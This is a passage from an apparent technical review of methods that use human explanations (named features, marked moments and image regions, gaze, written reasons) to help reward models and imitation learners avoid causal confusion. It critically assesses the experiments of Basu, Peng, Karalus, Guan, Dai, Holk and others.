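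In the pilot study, asking people to name a feature also seemed to make their comparisons more reliable. The estimated rationality of their comparisons was 1.6 when they only compared and 5.65 when they named a feature as well. If two drives differ by 0.5 in reward, people would pick the better one 69% of the time at a rationality of 1.6 and 94% of the time at 5.65. Participants themselves felt that the feature questions made them better at comparing.

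Basu and colleagues caution that the two methods selected different pairs. The pairs selected with feature questions had small differences on only a few features, which may be easier to judge. *Specifying Reward Functions* limits its pairs to two differing features for the same speculative reason. The estimate of β also depends on the scale of the reward differences, because β multiplies them. If people got the same share of comparisons right on pairs with reward differences 3.5 times smaller, the estimate would still rise from 1.6 to 5.6.

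The user study by Merker and colleagues separated the choice of pairs from the instruction to focus on a feature. The instruction improved the learned reward and lowered the workload that the twelve participants reported, which supports the idea that attention to features helps people compare trajectories.

### What people leave out

An evaluator who names one feature from a list reveals little about the others. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) try to learn from the omissions. They reason that the features people leave out when explaining a choice probably didn't matter to it.

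Their method adds two things to ordinary comparisons. The first is a set of feature-level comparisons, such as "do you prefer the size of A or the size of B?" and "do you prefer the colour of A or the colour of B?". Each answer has its own Bradley–Terry loss, computed from that feature's share of the reward. The total loss is a weighted average of the ordinary and feature-level losses, and equal weights worked best.

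Feature-level answers show which way each feature should go, but not how to trade one feature against another. In simulations by Merker and colleagues, when evaluators judged only the feature the robot was unsure about, the reward improved quickly at first but then levelled off or got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest. One of their human participants was also unsure how much priority to give the feature. Peng and colleagues keep the ordinary comparisons, which do show how to balance features if the pairs are varied enough.

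The other addition makes use of the features the evaluator doesn't mention. The evaluator says which features were important, and the software makes new pairs by swapping the values of the other features between the two options while keeping the preference. If the evaluator picks a large red box over a small blue one and mentions only size, the software records that a large blue box also beats a small red one.

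If s and c are the weights on size and colour, the original pair contributes log(1 + exp(−(s + c))) to the loss and the swapped pair contributes log(1 + exp(−(s − c))).

| Weights (size, colour) | Loss on the original pair | Loss on the swapped pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| (2, 2) | 0.018 | 0.693 | 0.711 |
| (0, 4) | 0.018 | 4.018 | 4.036 |

For any size weight, the total is lowest when the colour weight is zero, because the two pairs push the colour weight in opposite directions. With two features, the swapped pair also changes the probabilities of the three candidates exactly as the answer "size" did under Basu's formula. With more features, one explanation can produce more swapped pairs. If an evaluator mentions one feature out of six, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five.

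### Mushrooms and flights

Peng and colleagues tested the method on single choices between items, not on trajectories. In the first task, the learner had to find out which mushrooms a forager likes. Each mushroom had six features, each with three possible values, and the true reward depended on one, three or all six features. A simulated evaluator gave the answers. Both additions helped, and using them together worked best, especially with few comparisons. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, which fits the mechanism because there were then more irrelevant features to rule out.

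The second task was booking flights, with eight features such as price and number of stops. The explanations came from an existing dataset in which people described reward functions, for example "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". Peng and colleagues drew 20 of these reward functions at random, with their descriptions. GPT-4 converted each description into a zero or one for each of the eight features. The full method again found a more accurate reward from fewer comparisons, although the researchers had not tuned the prompt much.

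Then 36 people recruited online did the mushroom task, each answering 30 questions. Twelve people were assigned to each type of question: ordinary comparisons, comparisons with feature-level answers, and comparisons with both feature-level answers and a description of the important features. The third type produced the best rewards, again mainly when few features mattered.

However, Peng and colleagues gave these people reward functions, taught them to calculate scores and asked them to answer accordingly, rather than from their own tastes. The study shows that people can report weights they were given, but it doesn't show whether they know what decides their own preferences.

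People who answered about every feature took longer (p = 0.03), were more frustrated (p = 0.01) and found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02) than people who only compared mushrooms. Those who also described the important features showed no significant increase over the comparison-only group on any of these measures. This is encouraging, but surprising if they did the same work and then wrote a description as well. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that explanations take no extra effort.

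### When silence misleads

Inferring that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant can fail in several ways. Suppose both boxes are large and the evaluator prefers the red one "because of the colour". They leave out size only because it is the same in both clips, so a learner would be wrong to conclude that size never matters. Peng and colleagues considered making new pairs with any possible values for the unmentioned features, which would have taught the learner this mistake. They chose instead to swap only the values that occur in the pair, on the assumption that a feature is irrelevant "in this specific context, for these specific values". Swapping the sizes of two large boxes changes nothing, so this version does no harm here.

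Swapping the values of features the evaluator didn't mention is less safe when people take those features for granted. Suppose the arm passes 30 cm from a full cup in the preferred clip and 20 cm from it in the other. Both distances are fine, so the evaluator mentions only the size of the box, and the label stays correct if the distances are swapped. But a linear reward has a single weight for all distances, and the original and swapped pairs together push that weight to zero. The learner then has no reason to avoid 0 cm either, even though the swap was justified only for 20 and 30 cm.

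Features that an evaluator doesn't name can also matter together, even when each is too small to change the choice alone. Suppose size is worth 2 in a pair, colour 1.5 and speed 1, all in favour of A. An evaluator who names only the most important feature says "size". If the software swaps either colour or speed, A is still better. If it swaps both, A gets 2 and B gets 2.5, so the copied preference is wrong. Combining Basu's question, which asks for one feature, with Peng's inference about the rest is therefore risky. Peng and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking for all the important features, but people have to list them.

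Some features matter only together. In the Itch Scratching task of Tien and colleagues, a scratch requires both contact with the arm and movement. Suppose one clip has both, the other has neither, and the evaluator explains that "it touched the right spot". Swapping the movement between the clips leaves the first with contact but no movement and the second with movement but no contact. Neither is now a scratch, yet the first is still labelled as better, which teaches the robot to rest its tool on the patient's arm. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that somebody may prefer a football to a basketball without a preference about bounciness, colour or size.

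A list can include "scratching" as a feature in its own right, but then somebody has to know in advance which combinations matter.

### How much named features can save

Theorists have proved how much such explanations can help, mostly in classification. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that justifies each guess with an example. Shown a seahorse, it might guess "mammal" because a seahorse resembles a horse. The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and that living in water distinguishes it from a horse.

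Suppose the animals fall into m groups, each belonging to one class, and that for any two groups from different classes, a single feature separates them. The learner then makes at most m² mistakes, even with infinitely many features. It keeps at most one rule per group, and each mistake either starts a rule or adds a condition to one. Each added condition excludes at least one whole group, so no rule has more than m conditions. In a small demonstration with 101 animals and 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes. A feature may also be a combination of others, which covers cases like scratching, provided the teacher can name it.

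A reviewer for the 2018 NIPS conference, which published the paper, objected that this seems to shift the whole effort of building the model to the user. That's a fair point about the bound, which covers the learner's mistakes but not how hard it is for the teacher to find a good feature.

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, give an extreme case of the problem with the boxes. Each example is an endless row of zeros and ones, and its label is the entry at one unknown position. If the learner sees only labels, an opponent who picks the examples can make every guess wrong, because infinitely many positions always fit what the learner has seen. If the teacher explains mistakes, the learner can guess 0 until its first mistake. The teacher then names the position, and the learner never makes another mistake. Size and colour correspond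 to two positions whose entries have matched in every example so far.

These proofs assume that the teacher's explanations are true. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) allows some false ones, and its learner acts on a feature only after the teacher has given it several times. The bound on mistakes still doesn't depend on the number of features, but it grows quickly. For five groups it is 30 with a perfect teacher, and 104 if the teacher is unreliable on three examples and never gives the same misleading feature for two of them. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that in the worst case each false response can add about as many mistakes as the learner would make on the whole task with a perfect teacher. In ordinary learning from labels, each wrong label adds only about one mistake when there are many of them.

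*Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback* (Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak, 2019) has the result closest to reward learning. Its learner recommends articles one at a time, and the user rates each article and can highlight words that influenced the rating. The rating is linear in d features, of which only k matter, and the loss is the total rating missed by not always recommending the best article. Over T recommendations, this loss grows like d√T for a standard method, and like k√T plus a term of about 1/p² with highlighting, where p is the lowest chance that a user highlights any given relevant feature. If users wrongly highlight k′ irrelevant features, k becomes k + k′, a fairly small increase. In tests with words that real people had marked as relevant to newsgroup posts, the highlighting method beat the standard one.

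Because of the 1/p² term, a feature that users mention one time in ten adds about 100 to the loss, and one that they mention one time in a hundred adds about 10,000. If they never mention it, the guarantee fails. But the learner of Oswal and colleagues ignores a feature only until somebody mentions it, so silence delays learning about that feature without counting as evidence against it. For things that people take for granted, this is safer than Peng's swapping, though it learns less from each answer.

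Part of the saving comes from knowing that few features matter, which a learner can use without asking anyone why. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) proves that when only k of d features matter, the error after n comparisons can fall from about d/n to about (k/n) log d. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, that is roughly 69/n instead of 1,000/n. The faster rate depends on how the features vary together in the data. With the boxes, a preference for few features would rule out the mixed weights (2, 2), but (4, 0) and (0, 4) each use one feature and fit equally well. So assuming that few features matter can speed up learning without named features, but it can't choose between weights that fit equally well and use equally few features.

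### Correcting the learner's own explanation

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) deliberately broke a correlation from training in five simulated tasks, which none of the driving, mushroom or flight experiments did. It also reversed the roles, so that the learner shows how strongly its reward depends on each feature and a tester judges whether that is right.

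Their example is a self-driving car whose training data contain dogs only with people. The data fit a reward for stopping for people with dogs, but also one for stopping for either people or dogs. If the learner shows a low score for dogs, the tester can tell that the car may not stop for a lone dog, even though no such scene has come up. The tester then supplies the correct scores or picks the better of two sets, and the learner favours rewards whose scores resemble the approved ones.

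The table gives the average true reward in test environments where the training pattern no longer held. "Signed" scores show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, while "unsigned" scores show only how strongly it affects the reward. Both columns use choices between two sets of scores.

| Task | Pattern in training | Comparisons alone | Signed scores | Unsigned scores | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
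| WaterWorld | Water always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Dogs always with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | No lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | Good mobile signal where accidents are common | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | Coins and enemies in fixed colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

More trajectories of the same kind didn't fix the rewards learned from comparisons alone. Mahmud and colleagues used up to 2,048 trajectories, but accuracy in the test environments stopped improving at 128 for linear rewards and at 1,024 for the others. Signed explanations came close to the best possible result in four tasks and closed most of the gap in the fifth. This is much stronger evidence for the second premise than faster learning would be, because the explanations corrected errors that the extra trajectories had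 not.

Unsigned scores worked where the only difficulty was finding the right feature, as in WaterWorld, where the learner had to distinguish the water from its location. In DogWalk they led to worse behaviour than no explanations. The learner found out that dogs mattered, but not whether to stop for them. An evaluator who only names a feature leaves the same gap if the comparisons don't show whether the evaluator wants more or less of it. A menu should therefore offer "larger" and "smaller", or at least "more" and "less", instead of just "size".

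The evaluator in these experiments was simulated, and its answers revealed a lot about the reward. Mahmud and colleagues prove that a single correct set of signed scores reveals an entire linear reward, because the scores are the weights. Choosing between two sets of scores is more realistic. If the sets were random, each choice would on average rule out half of the possible rewards, and seven choices would rule out 99%. Mahmud and colleagues note that the sets may not be random in practice. Their experiments used 64 choices for linear rewards and 256 for the others.

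Karalus criticises both lines of work for their narrow scope. Basu's method needs a linear reward, and the method of Mahmud and colleagues needs features that people can understand. Nayak and colleagues avoid the first restriction by using ticked reasons as extra supervision for a neural network, but they still need somebody to write the list of reasons. A robot that receives only camera pixels has no "size" feature for an evaluator to tick.

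## Marking decisive moments and image regions

An evaluator can mark something without having a name for it, so nobody has to write a list of features first. This makes marks attractive for robots whose only input is pixels. Software can also derive marks from what an evaluator writes. But a mark carries less information than a ticked feature, and it sometimes omits the information the learner lacks.

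### What a mark rules out

When evaluators mark a moment or an image region, they indicate that it mattered to their decision, so anything outside it is less likely to be the reason. The mark doesn't show which property of the marked part was decisive, or whether the evaluator wants more or less of that property.

Suppose a background lamp is on in every training clip with the large red box and off in every clip with the small blue one. Rewards for size, redness and lamplight then fit the comparisons equally well, so each starts with a probability of one third. The evaluator now watches the arm lift the large red box and draws a rectangle around the box. If people who care about size or colour do this 95% of the time, and people who care about the lamp do it 5% of the time, the probability of the lamp falls below 3%, while size and colour rise to about 49% each. More rectangles around the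 box will never separate size from colour, whereas a single tick for "size" favoured size by about 7 to 1.

So a mark helps against a distractor in another part of the image or at another time, but not against redness, which is in the same place as size.

The comparison often shows the direction, since the preferred clip has the larger box. It did not in the Feeding task, where marking the spoon and the mouth would have helped no more than ticking "distance to the mouth". The true and learned rewards both change by 1 for every centimetre the spoon moves, so they are equally sensitive to its position on either side of the mouth.

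### Marked steps in a comparison

Karalus trains a neural reward model on comparisons in which the evaluator also marks the important steps of both segments. The method measures which steps the model's output is sensitive to and adds a penalty when they differ from the marked steps.

To measure sensitivity, the software computes the gradient of the reward with respect to every number in a step's input, such as a joint angle or a motor command. The gradient shows how fast the reward changes when that number changes slightly. Gradients of neural networks can be erratic, so the software averages them over 16 copies of the input, each with a little random noise added, a technique called SmoothGrad. It then adds up the absolute values of the averages within each step to get the step's saliency. For example, a step with two inputs whose averages are 1.5 and −0.5 has a saliency of 2.0. The saliencies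 of all the steps make up the saliency map.

The *annotation loss* treats each saliency as a prediction of whether the evaluator marked that step. The logistic function turns the saliency into a probability, and cross-entropy measures the misfit, as it does for comparisons. Take the three-step clip in which the evaluator marked only the second step, so that the row of marks is 0, 1, 0:

| Saliency of the three steps | Predicted chance of a mark | Annotation loss, summed over the steps |
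|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 2.0, 0.4 | 0.52, 0.88, 0.60 | 1.78 |
| 2.0, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.88, 0.52, 0.60 | 3.68 |

The second map peaks at the wrong step, and its loss is about twice as high. Karalus also softens the zeros and ones slightly, so that a mistaken mark does less damage.

The last ingredient is a *sparsity term*, the sum of the saliencies over all the steps. It reflects the assumption that people usually consider only a few steps important, so the model should be sensitive to only a few. Altogether,

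total loss = comparison loss + 0.25 × annotation loss + 0.23 × sparsity term

If we take the formulas as printed, these weights mean that a mark pulls the saliency of its step up with a force of at most 0.125, while the sparsity term pushes it down with a force of 0.23. Together, the two additions therefore discourage sensitivity at every step, though less than half as strongly at marked steps as at unmarked ones, and only the comparison loss encourages it.

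Karalus chose to have people mark whole steps rather than single entries of the state, because a robot's state often mixes readings from several sensors, which are hard for people to interpret, and because there would be far more entries to choose from. Marking whole steps keeps the method usable for almost any robot, but the marks can't separate two features of the same step.

### Faster learning in Hopper

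The experiments used three simulated bodies learning to move: Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In each task the agent trained for 2 million steps with 700 comparisons, and Karalus repeated every condition ten times. The baseline, PEBBLE, is the successor to the 2017 method and received the same number of comparisons but no marks. Every 10,000 steps, Karalus measured the policy's true reward over five episodes.

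The evaluator was a program that chose between segments by their true reward. Its marks, however, came from applying Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, to a policy that had already learned the task, to identify the important steps. Such marks show what a competent policy responds to, which may not be what made one segment better than the other.

With error-free choices, average reward during training was higher with marks in all three tasks, but the confidence intervals overlapped in Walker and HalfCheetah, so only Hopper showed a clear gain. Karalus then had the program make the five kinds of error that Lee and colleagues had defined, such as random picks and reversed answers. To compare learning speeds, he used the optimality gap, which measures how far the runs fell short of an ideal score. Marks clearly reduced the gap in quite a few of these cases and didn't hurt in the others.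 However, the errors only affect which segment the program prefers, so the tests don't cover a person who marks the wrong step.

Both methods eventually reached the same reward, which is more relevant to causal confusion than the gain in Hopper. If comparisons alone eventually lead to the same true reward, the marks had no lasting error to correct and can only have made learning faster, which was also Karalus's stated aim.

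The experiment couldn't have shown much else, because it had no planted distractor and no shifted test, and the learner kept getting new experience as its policy changed. HalfCheetah was also the task where Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward ranked the policies correctly. Marks might still reduce misidentification in a task like Reacher, where comparisons alone led to a spinning arm, but Karalus didn't test such a task.

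It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the marks. The published results compare PEBBLE with the full method, which includes the sparsity term, and that term needs no marks. A run with the sparsity term alone would have separated its effect from that of the marks.

Marking also takes the evaluator's time. Each comparison involves two segments of up to 50 steps, so somebody would have to look over up to 70,000 steps in 700 comparisons. Karalus accepts that marking takes more mental effort but argues that people would need to give fewer answers. Tests in which a program does the marking can't show whether fewer answers would make up for the extra effort.

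### Blurring what nobody marked

Guan and colleagues also use marks on image regions. Their method, EXPAND, alters the unmarked part of the picture and trains the network to give the same output as before, without examining the network's internals.

In EXPAND, the trainer labels single actions as good or bad instead of comparing trajectories, and there is no reward model. From these labels and the game's own reward, the agent learns a value for every action, the total reward it can expect after taking that action. A "good" label penalises the network if another action has a higher value. A "bad" label penalises it unless the action's value is at least 0.05 below that of the best alternative.

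The trainer also draws rectangles around the parts of the picture that mattered. For each labelled picture, the software makes five copies, blurring everything outside the rectangles differently in each. It adds these copies to the training data with the original label, so that braking at a stop sign still counts as good when the rest of the street is blurred. It also adds an auxiliary loss that grows with the difference between the action values for the original picture and those for the blurred copies. Each use of the copies helped on its own, and combining them worked best.

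Guan and colleagues blurred parts of the picture rather than pasting black patches over them because in some games a small black block has a meaning. In their taxi game, for example, a black square is the destination.

They tested EXPAND on this taxi game and four Atari games, with five runs each. Trained agents supplied the good and bad labels, and hand-written programs drew the rectangles. In Pong, for example, the programs drew them around the ball and both paddles. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND reached nearly optimal play with 35% fewer samples than the methods without marks. In the racing game Enduro, it needed 80,000 samples to reach a score that the best of those methods reached with 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same agent without rectangles.

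The benefit came from the information in the rectangles, not just from adding altered copies of the images, a common way to stretch a small dataset. Guan and colleagues tested this by blurring whole pictures and, separately, cropping them at random. Neither helped, and in some games both made the agent worse.

Guan and colleagues also tested an approach closer to Karalus's, in which the agent had a built-in attention map and an auxiliary loss penalised differences between the map and the rectangles. The agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. They suspect that matching the map conflicted with earning reward, which is already hard to learn. They took the weight of the auxiliary loss from earlier work on image classification, so a smaller weight might have done better. Karalus's results show that matching a map doesn't always ruin training, but he applied it to the reward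 model, which learns from labelled examples much as a classifier does.

In a small study, three graduate students taught the agent to play Enduro for up to 30 minutes per run, with or without rectangles. An object detector drew the rectangles in advance, so the students mostly had to remove the irrelevant ones. They gave an average of 2,026 labels with rectangles, 16% fewer than the 2,405 without. Both averages exceed one label per second, probably because the software copied each answer to all the frames shown in the preceding couple of seconds. The agent trained with rectangles played significantly better. Both versions had the same amount of the trainers' time, so this comparison is fairer than one that matches the number of questions.

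None of these experiments tested the agents under distribution shift. In the taxi game, Guan and colleagues moved the passengers to random places in every episode, so that no agent could succeed by memorising where the right passenger stood. This removed a likely source of causal confusion from the training data, so the comparison measured only how quickly each method learned.

EXPAND also treats anything the trainer leaves unmarked as irrelevant, a weakness it shares with the swapping method of Peng and colleagues. A trainer may mark a stop sign but not a pedestrian on the pavement, since the car should brake either way. The software then blurs the pedestrian, and the network may learn to ignore pedestrians even on streets without a stop sign.

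Yuan and colleagues built an annotation platform that lets people mark decisive moments and draw rectangles around image regions. They propose training a second network to predict which regions people would mark and giving its map to the policy along with the image, but they report no experiment on this design. Guan and colleagues tried something similar, using a predicted map to filter the image. Pong was the only task where this improved on using good and bad labels alone.

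Yuan and colleagues tested marks on moments, which they call keypoints. An annotator marks the key steps of a single segment, such as picking up a key and opening a door. A network learns to predict the nearest key state from the current one, and the policy receives that prediction as a subgoal. In two simulated mazes, this raised the average score from 59.5 to 131.7 and from 97.1 to 150.6. With three runs per maze and standard deviations between 25 and 60, the size of the gain is uncertain, especially in the second maze. The marks in this experiment help the policy optimize a reward function it already has, so the result doesn't show whether a learned reward is right.

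### A cup that always stands beside a bowl

Better evidence on causal confusion comes from imitation learning, in which a robot copies a person's demonstrations. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. If the bowl is always 10 cm to the left of the cup, "go to the cup" and "go to 10 cm right of the bowl" describe the same movement. If somebody moves the bowl 30 cm, a robot following the second rule misses the cup by 30 cm.

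In their method, the person sticks small printed cubes onto the important objects, and a camera tracks the position of each cube. While demonstrating, the person also says what matters, for example "pick up the cup". Software finds the objects that the person mentioned or tagged with a cube, and blacks out the rest of the image. Training then has two stages:

1. The robot learns to copy the person's actions from the blacked-out images. Part of its network must also reproduce the positions of the cubes.
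2. A second network receives the full images and learns to extract the same features that the first one found in the blacked-out images.

After training, the robot needs neither cubes nor speech. A cube is also more informative than a rectangle. The robot has to reproduce the cube's position, which guarantees that it keeps track of position, whereas a rectangle doesn't show whether the box's size, colour or position mattered. The robot has to work out any other relevant property, such as whether a light is on, from the demonstrations.

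Dai and colleagues tested a real robot arm on four tasks with deliberate distractors. In training, a yellow cup always stood behind the red button the arm had to press, a tomato can always appeared with the vegetables it had to stir, and a sauce bottle always appeared with the meat it had to scoop. These patterns no longer held in the tests. With 20 demonstrations per task (10 for the button), their robot succeeded significantly more often than two others, one that used language and one that received images of the important objects. The robot that received images succeeded less than 15% of the time in every task, partly because it had to find the objects again during the test and often lost them when the gripper touched them.

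The test conditions did differ from those in training, and the method that used marks outperformed the alternatives. But in three of the tasks the target also appeared in new places, so some of the advantage may come from handling new positions better rather than from ignoring the distractor. The alternatives also differed from the method in ways other than the marks.

In simulation, the robot had to pick up a red block, which the training demonstrations placed on the left or right of the table, never in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, the robot using marks almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while the others succeeded less than 20% of the time. However, the robot using marks had also trained on extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labeled with the block's position. These images required no demonstrations, but they probably included blocks in the middle, so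 they may have contributed to its success.

A study with ten students measured how much time the cubes and speech take. Each student had five minutes to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with cubes and speech and once without. They gave about nine demonstrations with them and eleven without. Attaching the cubes took less than 15 seconds. Dai and colleagues then trained both versions on seven minutes' worth of data, which was 13 demonstrations with cubes and speech and 15 without. The version with cubes and speech performed significantly better, so for this task adding them was a better use of the students' time than giving two more demonstrations.

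### Marks from eye movements

People can also mark a picture without doing anything extra, if a camera tracks their eyes. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. For each frame, the software turned the gaze points into a soft mask. The mask also included gaze from nearby frames, with less weight, because people remember what they have just seen and often look at things shortly before they matter.

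The imitating network had an auxiliary loss that compared this mask with a map of where its last image-processing layer was most active. This method also matches a map to human marks, and here it worked. In some of the Atari experiments, the training images displayed the player's previous action. Players often repeat an action, so a network can fit the demonstrations well by copying the display, but it then fails in the test. People had no reason to look at the display. The method improved on plain imitation by 179% more than the next best method did in the Atari experiments, and by 76% more in the driving simulator.

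Marks handle the display well as a distractor because it has its own place on the screen. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that a network can ignore distractors completely, but the proof assumes that distractors never affect where people look and that the gaze mask contains everything the network needs. They acknowledge that experts do get distracted. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) adds that gaze usually rests on a single point, although people also take in things at the edge of their vision. It therefore replaces human marks with maps from a vision-language model, on the grounds that marking by hand is also expensive and prone to error.

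Gaze data has also been used with comparisons, though of text rather than trajectories. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an earlier system, GazeReward, that gives a language reward model data on how long people looked at each word. This made the model's predictions of people's preferences more accurate. As with other gains in accuracy, the same improvement could occur even if the model had misidentified the reward.

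Of these experiments, only Karalus's combined marks with comparisons of trajectories, and it had no test that broke a correlation from training. The experiments with cubes and with gaze did have such a test, but their robots and agents learned from demonstrations. Marks can reduce causal confusion in a policy that copies people. They would probably do the same for a reward model, which is also a network that fits labelled examples, but these studies don't test that.

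### What a saliency map can miss

Matching a map to human marks helps only if the map shows what the model relies on. This is doubtful for gradient maps, because a gradient describes how the reward responds to tiny changes, and a model can depend heavily on something without responding to tiny changes in it.

A reward model might give 1 point if the lamp's brightness is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise, where the brightness is 0.9 when the lamp is on and 0.1 when it is off. The reward is flat around both values, so the gradient is zero, and noise as small as Karalus's (0.01) cannot move the brightness across the threshold. The saliency map is therefore blank at the lamp, although the lamp alone determines the score. Training against the map could encourage such thresholds, because this training does not penalize a steep change between the values that occur in the data.

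Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found a related gap inside two language reward models. Each model's score is the sum of contributions from 64 main components, plus small remaining terms. Nadaf ranked the components by how much they contribute, and again by how far the score moves when a component's activity on the preferred answer is replaced with its activity on the rejected one. If contributions showed what the model relies on, the correlation between the two rankings would be close to 1. It averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other.

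For one pair of answers, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points, although its contribution was unremarkable. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can compensate for a missing late component, whereas everything later depends on the early ones.

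This is more a warning than a refutation, because Nadaf ranked components inside a network, while Karalus ranks steps of the input. The correlations also come from only one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model. But they show that an exact breakdown of a reward model's score can be a poor guide to what happens when somebody changes a part.

A saliency map can arguably improve training even if it isn't a faithful description, and a test under shifted conditions can show whether it did. The gaze experiments support this argument for imitation, but none of these studies includes such a test for reward models that learn from comparisons.

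The better solution is to change the input instead of using the map, as EXPAND does. If the software dims the lamp below the threshold, the score falls from 1 to 0, and a penalty on that change reveals the dependence that the gradient did not show. Blurring is a rather weak way to change the input because it only mixes neighbouring pixels, so it can hide a small lamp but leaves a large bright window bright. With comparisons, the software could swap the unmarked backgrounds of the two clips and keep the preference, much as Peng and colleagues swap unmentioned features. A reward model that scored the lamp would then get the new pair wrong.

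None of these changes alters the inside of the rectangle, so they can't reveal a reward for redness. To detect one, the software would have to recolour the box and keep the label, which is safe only if someone has said that the colour doesn't matter.

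## Turning written reasons and tags into training signals

An evaluator can write a sentence or tick a tag to say that size mattered and colour didn't, and software then has to turn this into a training signal for the reward model. PREDILECT and the method of Nayak and colleagues both do this by adding terms to the usual comparison loss, without changing how the reward model computes its score. In PREDILECT the extra terms act on the reward at particular moments, while Nayak and colleagues train the network to predict the evaluator's tags as well as the preference.

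### From a sentence to a stretch of the clip

One participant in the corridor study by Holk and colleagues preferred a clip because the robot stayed farther from people and moved more slowly. GPT-4 turned this reason into two entries, "distance to humans, positive, high" and "speed, positive, low". Each entry contains a feature, a sentiment (whether the robot did well on that feature), and a magnitude (whether the feature's value was high or low). GPT-4 chose from a list of three features (distance to the goal, distance to humans, and speed), and its prompt also included a short description of the robot's task.

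The reward model needs to know where in the clip this applies. Software therefore computes the features at every step of the preferred clip. For each entry, it looks for the stretch, of a fixed length, where the feature is highest or lowest. Suppose the clip has six steps and a stretch has two:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest person (m) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
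| Speed (m/s) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If the search uses averages, it picks steps 4 and 5 for distance and steps 5 and 6 for speed. Holk and colleagues call such stretches highlights. Both are positive because both sentiments were positive. A complaint about the preferred clip would produce a negative highlight.

A highlight's score is the sum of the reward model's outputs over its steps, with less weight on the earlier ones. The stated aim is to raise the score of positive highlights and lower the score of negative ones. However, the printed formulas add the average score of the positive highlights to the loss and subtract the average score of the negative ones. If the weights on these two terms are positive, minimising the loss lowers the reward where the participant was pleased and raises it where they were not. Holk and colleagues don't give the weights, which could be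 negative, but a slip in the printed signs is more likely. Taken literally, the formulas would penalise a simulated runner for its fastest stretches, which would be unlikely to help it learn faster.

With the signs corrected, a highlight term keeps pushing the reward up no matter how high it already is, whereas the comparison loss flattens out once the model predicts the answer confidently. The reward model's last layer bounds this growth by limiting every output to between −1 and 1.

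### The name of the feature gets lost

The participant named two features, but the reward model receives only time steps. The loss does not link the higher reward at steps 4 and 5 to distance.

For the robot arm, PREDILECT would turn "because it picks up the large box" into a highlight on the steps where the arm holds the box. The highlight loses the sentence's distinction between size and colour. It also doesn't rule out a reward for lamplight, because if a lamp stays on throughout the clip, that reward raises every step, including the highlighted ones.

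Highlights can help against a distractor that comes and goes within a clip. Over many clips, highlights for "distance to humans, high" fall wherever the distance is large, regardless of what else is happening, so a reward for distance fits them better than a reward for something unrelated.

Holk and colleagues say that explanations mitigate causal confusion, but the first author's doctoral thesis suggests a narrower meaning for the term. In *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Holk (2025) traces the confusion to the assumption that somebody who prefers a trajectory prefers all of it. Highlights address that problem by showing which steps deserve credit, but a model can credit the right steps and still reward the wrong feature.

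### Half as many questions

Holk and colleagues first tested PREDILECT without language, using a simulated evaluator in Reacher and in Cheetah, a running task. The evaluator selected the segment with the higher true reward, with a 10% error rate. To explain its choice, it added a highlight when one feature crossed a threshold. That feature was forward speed in Cheetah and distance to the target in Reacher.

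PREDILECT learned faster with 200 questions than training on comparisons alone did with 400. Its final reward in Cheetah was 2,378. Training on highlights alone apparently reached only 635 with 200 questions and 968 with 400, so highlights and comparisons seem to work much better together.

However, the program's explanations gave the learner much more information than a person's would. The true reward in Cheetah is mostly forward speed, so highlighting the fastest stretch comes close to showing the learner where the reward is. Given what Tien and colleagues found, Reacher is the better of the two tasks for testing causal confusion, but Holk and colleagues report only learning curves for it.

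### Forty people and a corridor

For the study with people, Holk and colleagues recruited 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded three who failed an attention check, leaving two groups of 20. Participants imagined being one of the three people in a simulated corridor, watched pairs of clips of a robot heading for a star, and answered 20 questions each, which gave 400 answers per group. One group could also type a reason after each choice. Both groups began with the same pairs, and the software trained each reward model once, on the whole batch.

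The policy's reward settled just above 0.8 with explanations and around 0.6 without. These numbers are hard to interpret because Holk and colleagues don't define the reward they plot. If it is the output of each group's own reward model, the two curves aren't on the same scale, and a high value wouldn't show good behaviour. Both groups also answered the same number of questions, but the group giving explanations needed extra time to type them.

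People often left the text box empty. Overall, they had no preference in 13.75% of the questions, and when they had one, they gave a reason 61.44% of the time. If the group with the text box had no preference at the overall rate, 400 questions produced about 212 reasons.

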